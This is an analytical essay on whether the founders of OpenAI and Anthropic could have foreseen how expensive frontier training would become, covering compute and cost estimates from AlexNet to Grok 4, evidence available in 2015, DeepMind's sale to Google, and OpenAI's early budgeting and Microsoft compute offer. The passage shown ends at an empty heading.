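# Could the founders of AI safety labs have foreseen how expensive frontier training would become?

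## What happened to training costs, and what "foreseeable" means

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large AI models, including those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Anthropic's founders, most of them former OpenAI staff, started it in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Both groups said they wanted advanced AI to be safe and benefit people broadly. Both companies have since raised billions of dollars from investors and larger technology firms, largely because training a leading model became so expensive.

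People who supply billions of dollars want something in return, and their demands can pull a lab away from its founders' purpose. So it matters whether the founders could have known how much money they would need. If the evidence available in 2015 or 2021 already pointed to billions, they either accepted that risk or overlooked it; otherwise, they were mostly unlucky. Deciding which is true requires a record of how training costs changed and a definition of "foreseeable" strict enough to keep out hindsight bias.

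### From operations to dollars

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During a training run, a cluster of chips processes data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. "Compute" is the amount of calculation this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations a chip performs per second.

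Many papers use a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, rounds this to 10²⁰. It also warns that two counts of the same run can differ by a factor of two, because chips can multiply and add in one step, which some software counts as one operation and chip makers count as two.

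GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how a cost follows from a count of operations. Training it took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or some 3,600 petaflop/s-days. Lambda's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview from a company that sells computing for AI work, converted this into money by assuming V100 chips (Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors, or GPUs, of the time) working at 28 teraFLOP/s, or 2.8 × 10¹³ operations per second:

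- 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, which is about 3.1 million chip-hours
- 3.1 million chip-hours × $1.50 an hour ≈ $4.7 million

Lambda printed 355 GPU-years and $4.6 million, which is the same answer up to rounding.

The operation count used as an input is credible. A standard rule puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a short piece of text. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP implies about 300 billion tokens, which matches what OpenAI reported.

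Lambda's speed figure is odder, because Lambda called 28 teraFLOP/s "theoretical", while Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, list the V100's peak as 125 teraFLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. No cluster gets near its peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that the main phase of training achieves 15% to 35% of peak on more recent chips. Lambda's figure is 22% of the V100's peak, so it is a sensible guess at the speed actually achieved, but not the theoretical limit. Assuming 15% to 35% instead gives a cost between about $3 million and $7 million.

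The price is the least certain input. Lambda used the lowest three-year reserved cloud rate it could find, and OpenAI may have paid a different rate under its own arrangement with Microsoft. Still, any plausible price gives an estimate of a few million dollars. Anyone with a published operation count and a cloud provider's price list could have made this kind of estimate in 2020 or in 2015.

Forecasting also requires growth rates. Researchers usually quote a doubling time, which is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. The quantity then grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months) each year. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for the training compute of leading language models, or about fivefold growth a year. Small changes in doubling time make a large difference to annual growth. The 3.4-month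 doubling time that OpenAI published in 2018 means more than elevenfold growth a year.

Improvements in price-performance, the number of operations that a dollar of hardware or rented computing buys, have offset some of the growth in cost. Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, or about 32% a year, and now reports growth of 49% a year since 2023. Cost growth is roughly compute growth divided by price-performance growth. Dividing fivefold annual growth in compute by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs on the same dashboard. Most of the growth in compute has therefore come from developers spending more, with cheaper chips accounting for only a small part.

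### The record from 2012 to 2025

Final-run cost covers only the training run that produces the released model, not experiments, staff or serving users. Outsiders estimate it in two ways. The owner's cost is the value the chips lose during the run, plus electricity. The rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a cloud price, as in the GPT-3 example. Cottier and colleagues used both methods for frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. They counted a model as frontier if its training run was among the ten largest by compute when it was released. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average, but the researchers trust the owner's figures more because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates.

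Their data begin in October 2015, so AlexNet needs a separate estimate. AlexNet, the University of Toronto image-recognition model that started the current wave of deep learning in 2012, took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimated that an hour of GPU computing at one gigaFLOP/s (10⁹ operations per second) cost $3.4 × 10⁻⁶ in 2017, assuming about three years' use of the hardware. At that price, training AlexNet would have cost about 50 cents. Chips in 2012 provided perhaps a quarter as much computing per dollar and would have run well below their peak speed, but the total is still under $10 after adjusting for both. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

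For the years between, Voronoi, a data graphics site, reproduces training cost estimates from Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, which are based on chip rental prices. Nana Bianca's *Charted* reposts a later list that seems to use the same method. The newest model with a credible estimate is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. At about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million, and a calculation based on depreciation and power gives the same figure.

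| Year | Model (developer) | Owner's cost | Rental cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | under $10 | – | arithmetic from AI Impacts' hardware price |
| 2017 | Transformer (Google) | – | $930 | Voronoi |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | about $2 million | $4.7 million | arithmetic from Cottier and colleagues; Lambda's inputs |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $40 million | $79 million | Cottier and colleagues; Nana Bianca |
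| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | $30 million | $192 million | Cottier and colleagues; Nana Bianca |
| 2024 | Grok-2 (xAI) | – | $107 million | Nana Bianca |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | – | $170 million | Nana Bianca |
| 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | $490 million | $490 million | Epoch AI |

Any single figure here could be badly off. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs, so GPT-4's $40 million could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. The Gemini Ultra figure is even less certain. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Google makes its own chips, called TPUs, for about $5,000 each. Google rents them out for far more than that implies, which is why the columns differ sixfold. Their estimates were too low when checked against the training logbook for OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3. The logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million,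 while they estimated $1.5 million at rental prices and $700,000 by the owner's method. Grok 4's chip-hours are based on xAI's public statements, which Epoch calls vague.

The growth rate is more certain than the individual cost estimates, because an error that inflates every estimate by the same factor doesn't change it. Cottier and colleagues found that costs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 by the owner's method (90% range 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5-fold at rental prices. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, which was not in their data, rental cost rose about a hundredfold in five years, or 2.5-fold a year again. But the choice of starting point can distort this kind of calculation. Starting from the original Transformer gives about fivefold a year, mainly because the Transformer, though hugely influential, was cheap to train even for 2017.

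The record stops in 2025 because companies stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate costs. In September 2026 Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both closed models, lead Epoch's capabilities index in *Our latest work*, a list of its publications up to early December. Neither has a credible public cost estimate, nor does Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost in Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, but it covers only models whose cost somebody could estimate, so the true record is probably higher. Cottier and colleagues extended their 2.4-fold trend and expected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in an April 2024 interview that developers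 would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

### What a laboratory has to pay for

A founder who forecast every number in that table correctly would still have planned for far too little money, because final training runs are a small part of the total cost.

Developing a model also requires experiments before the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total compute for a single model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Including these experiments raises GPT-4's hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. Staff costs are additional, and made up 29% to 49% of total development cost across the four models they examined. A company's total research spending is higher still, because it also covers models that are never released, basic research and generating synthetic training data. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent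 about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 23% and 12% of their research compute on final runs. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but all three companies spent most of their research compute on work other than final runs.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the owner's cost of the run. The chips keep most of their value afterwards and can train other models, but somebody has to raise the $800 million before the run starts. Renting only partly avoids this, because cloud companies want long commitments before they build.

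Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, gives the best view so far of the total. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use of its models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the same six months, so operating expenses were about $17 billion.

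The latest figures at the three levels are $490 million for one final run (xAI, 2025), at least $5.93 billion for half a year of research compute and internal use, and $17 billion for all costs over half a year. They come from different companies and years, so the ratios between them would not mean much. The tenfold gap at OpenAI in 2024 is a better guide to how far a forecast of run costs falls short.

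Spending has kept climbing since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion, so customers are now paying most of its running costs. The financial pressure comes from what Anthropic has promised to buy. Tom's Hardware puts its chip and cloud contracts at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower total, presumably because the two count different commitments. Both totals are many times what Anthropic earns in a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing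 bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says the largest laboratories' building plans would cost far more than their current profits and possibly more than they can raise by themselves.

### Grades and objects of foresight

When someone says that the founders "should have seen this coming", the claim could be weak or strong. There are three grades of it.

An outcome is conceivable if a thoughtful person at the time could have imagined it. This standard is very easy to meet. Half-billion-dollar training runs were conceivable in 2012, but so were many things that never happened, and founders are not obliged to plan for all of them.

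An outcome is supported by available evidence if the founders had data and methods that pointed to it, or could readily have assembled them. "Foreseeable", used without qualification, means this grade. It depends on what people could know when they decided, regardless of how things turned out. What founders could be expected to foresee therefore changed over time, as scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute, gave founders in 2021 a kind of evidence that founders in 2015 lacked.

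An outcome was actually forecast if some identifiable person stated it beforehand. This grade is the easiest to document, but a forecast isn't always stronger than evidence that was available at the time. A person can guess right for bad reasons, and a strong trend can be visible in public data for years without anyone extrapolating it. It also matters who made the forecast, because the founders may never have read an outside researcher's number, while a forecast they wrote themselves would settle whether they foresaw the outcome.

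The grade also depends on which of three things the founders had to foresee: that costs would rise, how far, or how soon. Predicting that costs would rise was much easier than predicting how far, because it only required noticing that compute was growing faster than price-performance. Predicting how far requires a growth rate, and errors in growth rates compound. Epoch has made serious estimates of both 2.4-fold a year and, on its current dashboard, 3.5-fold. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies a cost about 6,300 times and the higher rate about 276,000 times, so a $1,000 run would become a $6 million run or a $276 million run.

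For someone choosing a legal form, "how far" probably matters most. A nonprofit with a few rich donors can pay for several models like GPT-3, but not $17 billion every six months. "How soon" determines whether there is time to adapt. Founders who expect such a bill in twenty years can start as a charity and reorganise later, but those who expect it in three years need to settle the legal form at the start. So a founder could be right that costs would rise, wrong about how far and how soon, and end up with an organisation that cannot fund its own plan.

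Outside capital means money from investors or corporate partners who expect a return or commercial access. It excludes donations of any size.

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's conduct away from its founding purpose. Capital-driven drift is the part caused by dependence on outside capital, rather than by new leaders, new beliefs or ordinary ambition.

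## What the evidence showed by the end of 2015

OpenAI's founders had no chart of training compute when they announced their lab in December 2015. OpenAI staff published the first well-known one in *AI and compute* (2018). But the early papers behind that chart were already public, and a careful founder could have estimated from them how training compute was growing. The founder could also have looked at experiments with more data and bigger models, forecasts of human-level AI based on computer speed, and the example of DeepMind, a London lab with similar ambitions that had already sold itself to Google.

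### Compute per result

Researchers usually reported which chips they used and how long training took, and that is enough for a rough estimate. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 teraFLOP/s. If the cards reached a third of their peak, the sum is:

- 2 cards × 0.00158 petaFLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

Directly counting the operations in the network gives 0.0054, so the two methods agree well. The table shows the same kind of estimate from *AI and compute* for some prominent results of the next three years.

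| Model | Date | Task | Hardware and time | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | autumn 2012 | images | 2 GPUs, 5–6 days | 0.0054–0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | September 2014 | translation | 8 GPUs, 10 days | 0.085–0.093 |
| VGG | September 2014 | images | 4 GPUs, 15 days | 0.098–0.12 |
| ResNet | December 2015 | images | – | 0.117 |
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | speech | 16 GPUs, 5 days | 0.25–0.30 |

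Anyone could have worked out the last row in 2015, without waiting until 2018. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described a speech recogniser from the Silicon Valley lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company. It reported that 16 GPUs sustained about 50 teraFLOP/s and finished training in three to five days. Five days at that speed comes to 0.25 petaflop/s-days.

Some of the founders knew this research first-hand. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, had co-written the AlexNet and Seq2Seq papers. Dario Amodei, who joined OpenAI in 2016 and later co-founded Anthropic, worked on Deep Speech 2. His name comes first on that paper only because the list is alphabetical.

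From AlexNet to Deep Speech 2, compute grew roughly 50-fold in 3.2 years, or 3.4-fold a year. The growth was less consistent than those two end points suggest. ResNet, Microsoft's winning entry in the main image-recognition contest of 2015, used no more compute than VGG had a year earlier. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, came out after AlexNet and used about 1/200 as much compute.

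There was also a technical reason to expect a slowdown. According to *AI and compute*, researchers between 2014 and 2016 got diminishing returns from splitting a training run across more chips. Amodei and colleagues tested communication between chips on up to 128 GPUs but trained all their models on 8 or 16.

### What more data and bigger models bought

A trend in compute matters more if there is a reason for it to continue, and the obvious reason would be that bigger training runs reliably give better results. Evidence for this was accumulating well before 2015, although most of it was about the amount of training data.

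*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) studied the problem of choosing between words that people often confuse. Most researchers at the time trained and compared their methods on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill used orders of magnitude more, which they could do cheaply because any correctly written text already contains the right answers. Data Skeptic's *Very Large Corpora and Zipf's Law* recounts the surprise at how much adding text could, by itself, improve accuracy.

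Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), three researchers at Google, turned this into a general recommendation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued for using the huge amounts of data already available instead of hoping for carefully labelled data that nobody had. Their example was a trillion-word collection that Google had released in 2006. It was full of spelling and grammar mistakes, but it was a million times larger than the tidy Brown Corpus that linguists had relied on.

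A founder would have learned little about costs from either work, because both concerned data, and the methods of the time could process a lot of text without much computing. A founder could have accepted everything in them and still expected to run a lab on an academic budget.

Deep Speech 2 was closer to the point, because its makers measured how errors fell as they scaled up a neural network. They trained the same 68-million-parameter model on random fractions of their English recordings and counted the percentage of words it got wrong on ordinary speech:

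| Hours of speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% |

Amodei and colleagues described this as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by about 40%. The fit is loose, since the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53% and the next by 39%, so returns were already shrinking a little. They also found that increasing the model from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the error from 10.59% to about 7.75%.

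A founder could have worked out in 2015 what this meant for cost. If tenfold more data removes 40% of the error, halving the error takes about 23 times as much data and at least that much more compute, depending on whether the model also has to grow. Cutting the error to a quarter takes over 500 times the compute. Anyone who expected this curve to hold and wanted much better systems should have expected to spend much more on training.

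But the curve covered only speech recognition, where the room for improvement was shrinking. Deep Speech 2 beat human transcribers on three of four tests of clearly read speech, and the team suspected that a general system could gain little more on such tests. Nobody had shown that similar curves held for abilities with no obvious limit. In 2015 it was reasonable to read these results as showing how to build a good speech recogniser for a few thousand dollars.

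### Forecasts from computer speed

A separate group of writers had spent decades thinking about computing power and human-level AI. They usually estimated how many operations a second the brain performs, then extended the trend in computer speed to find when computers would match it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* names the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom as people who derived timelines from such estimates.

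Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. He noted that recent doubling times were as short as twelve months, which would mean a thousandfold increase every decade. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* extended similar trends to conclude that machines would out-think people within a few decades. In *Computers vs. Brains*, the neuroscientists Aamodt and Wang (2009) objected that Kurzweil had neglected important differences between brains and computers.

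Shane Legg is the most relevant of these forecasters because he went on to co-found an AI lab. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. He thought 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with an average of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036, but he did not estimate what it would cost to build. He concluded from the hardware trend that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore", and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, though more computing power would help them search and let them use less efficient ones.

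AI Impacts came closest to estimating a price. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) presented its estimate in May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's launch. The researchers compared brains and computers by how fast they move information internally, then multiplied the brain's estimated speed by the cost of hardware per unit of speed. This put the cost of matching a brain at between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. Supercomputers cost roughly $2,000 to $40,000 an hour to run, so the low end of the estimate was already affordable.

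Running such a machine for a year would therefore have cost between $41 million and $1.5 billion. Those figures might well have worried a founder, but they are a poor guide to the cost of a project, because that would also depend on how long hardware as fast as a brain had to run before it learned anything.

These estimates also wrongly suggested that costs would fall. AI Impacts guessed that performance per dollar grew tenfold every four years, so the same machine would cost a hundredth as much by 2023, and human-level hardware would cost less than $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years. This kind of forecast assumes that the amount of computing needed is fixed while its price keeps falling, so a founder who waits pays less. In reality, the amount grew faster than the price fell. AI Impacts did hint at this on the same page, remarking that using thousands of machines would already make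 economic sense if it could produce human-level AI.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. They also worried about who would control it. In January 2014, they sold the company to Google. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* reported the price at the time as £400 million.

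DeepMind, a lab with a mission like OpenAI's, had given up its independence to a company with money and computers. Its sale seemed like a warning to OpenAI's founders, but whether it was a warning about compute costs depends on why DeepMind's founders sold.

Hassabis has said that compute was the main reason. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he recalled thinking that Google would speed up the work "mostly because they had obviously enormous compute power". Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), reporting on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, also describes him as having understood that whoever could afford to keep going would win.

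Both accounts date from 2026, when the cost of AI training was well known. In a statement City AM printed in 2014, Hassabis said the partnership would "turbo-charge our mission", but he didn't mention computers. Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, which drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reported that Hassabis didn't need to sell. According to Hodson, DeepMind had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. His account is compatible with the 2026 accounts, since a company can be solvent and still want a much bigger computer. Together, they make the sale evidence that compute was valuable in 2014, but not that an independent lab was about to run out of money for it.

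DeepMind's accounts would not have settled the question. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014), covering the last year before the sale, used a format that let small British companies leave out their profit and loss statement. The large losses came later. Hodson gives a loss of £282 million for 2017, when DeepMind spent £200 million on staff and billed other companies in Google's group £54 million. That implies total costs of around £336 million, about 60% of them for people. A founder studying DeepMind even two years after OpenAI's launch could have concluded that the expensive part of an AI lab was its researchers. (The accounts may understate compute if Google provided it below market price.)

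The sale was better evidence about control. Hodson reports that before the sale closed, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that put any future AGI technology under a panel rather than under Google alone. DeepMind's founders bargained for this protection, so they plainly thought a rich owner could threaten their purpose. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was close to these events. A trust he led held a small stake in DeepMind, and according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, he tried to buy the company in 2014.

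By the end of 2015, OpenAI's founders knew that DeepMind had sold to Google, but they couldn't yet know how little its safeguards would protect it. Hassabis and Suleyman later got a $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman to make DeepMind independent again, Axios reports, and lawyers and bankers spent three years trying unsuccessfully to persuade Google to let it go. Hassabis had also obtained a promise that Google would never use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that the promise no longer holds, and attributes some of Google's leverage over Hassabis to his need for its computers.

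### Extending the trend to 2023

The calculation below extends the compute trend to estimate what a founder would have predicted for the cost of a final training run in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. It is a reconstruction, and there is no sign that anyone did this calculation in 2015.

Deep Speech 2 used 16 GPUs for five days, or 1,920 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $2,000 to $4,000. Baidu would have paid far less because it owned its chips. At AI Impacts' 2017 hardware price, they lost only about $40 of value during the run. The projection also requires growth rates for compute and price-performance. For price-performance, 1.2-fold growth a year is a cautious assumption, while AI Impacts' figure of tenfold growth every four years implies about 1.8-fold a year.

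- Compute growth over 7.25 years at 3.4-fold a year: about 7,100-fold
- Price-performance growth over the same period: 3.75-fold at the slow rate, 71-fold at the fast rate
- Cost growth: 7,100 ÷ 3.75 ≈ 1,900-fold, or 7,100 ÷ 71 ≈ 100-fold
- Projected cost in 2023: $3.8 million to $7.6 million, or $200,000 to $400,000

If price-performance improved by 32% a year, as Epoch AI later measured, the projected cost would be $1.9 million to $3.8 million. GPT-4's training run cost an estimated $79 million at rental prices, ten times the highest projection and about 400 times the lowest. Even the lowest plausible cost to an owner of the hardware, $12 million, is above every projection. The forecast of compute was also far too low. It implies a run of about 2,000 petaflop/s-days in 2023, but GPT-3 had already used 3,600 in 2020.

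The result is also very sensitive to which models the founder picked:

| Growth measured from | Growth in compute a year | 2023 cost, fast price-performance | 2023 cost, slow price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to VGG | 4.5-fold | $1.5–3.1 million | $29–58 million |
| AlexNet to Deep Speech 2 | 3.4-fold | $200,000–400,000 | $3.8–7.6 million |
| AlexNet to ResNet | 2.6-fold | $26,000–51,000 | $480,000–960,000 |
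| VGG to Deep Speech 2 | about 2-fold | $4,300–8,600 | $81,000–160,000 |

All four rows use models that were public by the end of 2015, and the projections range from about $4,000 to $58 million. Someone who ended the trend at VGG and assumed slow hardware progress would have projected a cost fairly close to GPT-4's. But they would have had to ignore the newest evidence, which showed that growth had slowed since VGG.

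Measurement error adds to the uncertainty, because OpenAI's staff aimed to estimate each model's compute only to within a factor of two or three. If the overall 50-fold rise were off by a factor of two, annual growth would be 2.7-fold or 4.2-fold instead of 3.4-fold.

A more basic problem with the exercise is that it assumes the founder knew what to extrapolate. In 2015 training compute was one of many things a researcher might have tracked, and its importance is much easier to see now. The most striking demonstrations came just too late. DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, in January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, and beat a world champion with it in March. By the end of that year Google researchers had used 800 GPUs for 28 days on a project called Neural Architecture Search. It took about a hundred times the compute of Deep Speech 2, although that compute was spread across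 12,800 small networks instead of going into one large one. At the trend of 3.4-fold growth a year, that increase would have taken nearly four years.

### Direction, size and timing

Founders could have foreseen in 2015 that training costs would rise. Training compute was growing 3.4-fold a year, faster than even the most optimistic estimate of growth in price-performance, and the Deep Speech 2 results gave developers a reason to keep increasing it. The evidence for rising costs was stronger than the evidence for flat or falling ones, but it wasn't overwhelming, since the growth rate since VGG would barely have outpaced hardware that improved 1.8-fold a year.

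Founders could not have reliably foreseen the size of the increase. A training run costing tens of millions of dollars by 2023 was conceivable, and one selective reading of the data pointed to it, but the central projection was a few million at most. Including the rest of the lab's research would not have raised the projection enough to matter much. Even a founder who knew to multiply the projected cost of a run by ten, the ratio at OpenAI in 2024, would have expected research compute to cost $2 million to $76 million in 2023, which a few very rich donors could pay.

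The extrapolated trend does eventually reach enormous sums, but later than actual costs did. It passes GPT-4's $79 million between 2025 and 2032, two to nine years late, and $1 billion between late 2027 and 2036. So a founder who took the trend seriously and looked twenty years ahead had reason to expect costs that donations would struggle to cover, but would also have expected a decade or more to prepare for them.

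## What OpenAI's founders planned to spend, 2015–2016

Their published emails suggest that OpenAI's founders set their budget without projecting the cost of computing. The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's replies to it, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* presents them in date order. The founders wrote a lot about pay, publicity and control, but very little about computers until September 2016. The collection is incomplete, so somebody may have estimated the cost of computing in an unreleased document. But in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) dates its first calculations of how much compute AGI might need to early 2017, more than a year after the launch.

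### From ten people to a billion dollars

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator (YC), suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk. The plan he sent on 24 June was much smaller and included nothing about hardware. The lab would start with 7 to 10 people in a spare YC building in Mountain View, California, and expand from there. A foundation would own the technology. Researchers would get a competitive salary plus YC equity, so that their chance of getting rich wouldn't depend on what they built.

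A lab of that size is cheap. In November, Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, was sending out offer letters with a salary of $175,000. Ten researchers at that salary would cost $1.75 million a year. According to OpenAI, he and Altman initially planned to raise $100 million, enough to pay those ten salaries for 57 years, so they must have expected to grow a great deal or to buy other things. No published email breaks down the $100 million.

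On 22 November, Musk told Brockman that they needed to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

So the tenfold increase came from a worry about appearances rather than a calculation that the lab would need the money. Still, a lab that has to keep up with its rivals can learn something from their budgets, and Musk's number turned out to be closer to the eventual cost than an extrapolation of training compute would have been.

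The public announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), followed on 11 December. It named six people and three organisations as donors, including Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud computing business. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in "the next few years". The announcement does not mention what computing would cost or what the rest of the money was for.

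### Pay came first

On the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He wanted to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before the offers arrived. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000, to $275,000. In his welcome message to the staff, Musk called recruiting the best people their most important consideration.

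In February 2016, Brockman described in more detail how competitors were paying far more than OpenAI. New recruits to OpenAI would get $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, which they could take in YC or SpaceX stock. Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, and Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI wanted to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Musk told Brockman to offer more, and said OpenAI would lose to DeepMind unless it got the best people in the world.

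The founders' clearest statement about compute came the same week, in Sutskever's reply to Musk on 19 February. Musk had written that DeepMind's chances were rising every year, given its resources, and that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months. Sutskever answered that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and those came from top people. Massive clusters of computers were useful and well worth getting, he wrote, but they "play a less important role".

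He added in brackets that "computers may be too slow, too, but we can't tell", though he knew the subject as well as anyone. In the published emails of 2015 and 2016, this is the closest any founder came to saying that compute might hold the lab back. If computers turned out to be too slow, the lab would have to wait for better ones or buy a very large number of them, and the emails contain no plan for paying for such a purchase.

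### Microsoft's offer

On 16 September 2016 Altman sent Musk a draft agreement under which Microsoft would sell OpenAI cloud computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years. If OpenAI used less than $10 million worth, it would still owe Microsoft the difference.

This must have looked like plenty. At the $1 to $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for Deep Speech 2, and with GPUs as fast as Baidu's, the whole allowance comes to:

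- $60 million ÷ $1–2 per GPU-hour = 30–60 million GPU-hours
- 30–60 million GPU-hours ÷ 1,920 per run ≈ 16,000–31,000 runs the size of Deep Speech 2
- 16,000–31,000 runs × 0.25 petaflop/s-days ≈ 3,900–7,800 petaflop/s-days

GPT-3's final training run took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's leaders considered the terms generous enough to pursue, but three years of computing on those terms would have covered one or two such runs. OpenAI released GPT-3 less than four years later.

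Microsoft wanted publicity in return. Under the draft, OpenAI would test Microsoft's AI software, promote it to other developers and "evangelize" Microsoft as its preferred cloud provider. Altman would appear with Microsoft's chief executive at a company event. Musk wrote that reading this made him feel nauseous. He was willing to let Microsoft donate spare computing time, but without a contract, so that either side could end the arrangement.

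Altman answered that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the clause. He also said that OpenAI had at first wanted only donated spare capacity, but that there was a contract because "the team wanted more certainty" that computers would be available. OpenAI's researchers, at least, were already worried about running short of computers.

Four days later Musk's aide Sam Teller reported new terms. Microsoft would do the deal for "a full $50m", either side could end it at any time, and OpenAI would decide what counted as a good-faith effort to use Microsoft's products. The $50 million is probably the value of the discount, $60 million minus $10 million, though Teller didn't say so. Musk agreed, provided that Microsoft didn't use the deal in its marketing.

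This was a small early example of the pressure that outside capital can bring. A large company asked for commercial favours in exchange for computers that OpenAI wanted. OpenAI got most of the conditions removed within a week, probably because it could have managed without the deal. It would be in a weaker bargaining position once its research depended on a supplier's computers.

### What donors gave

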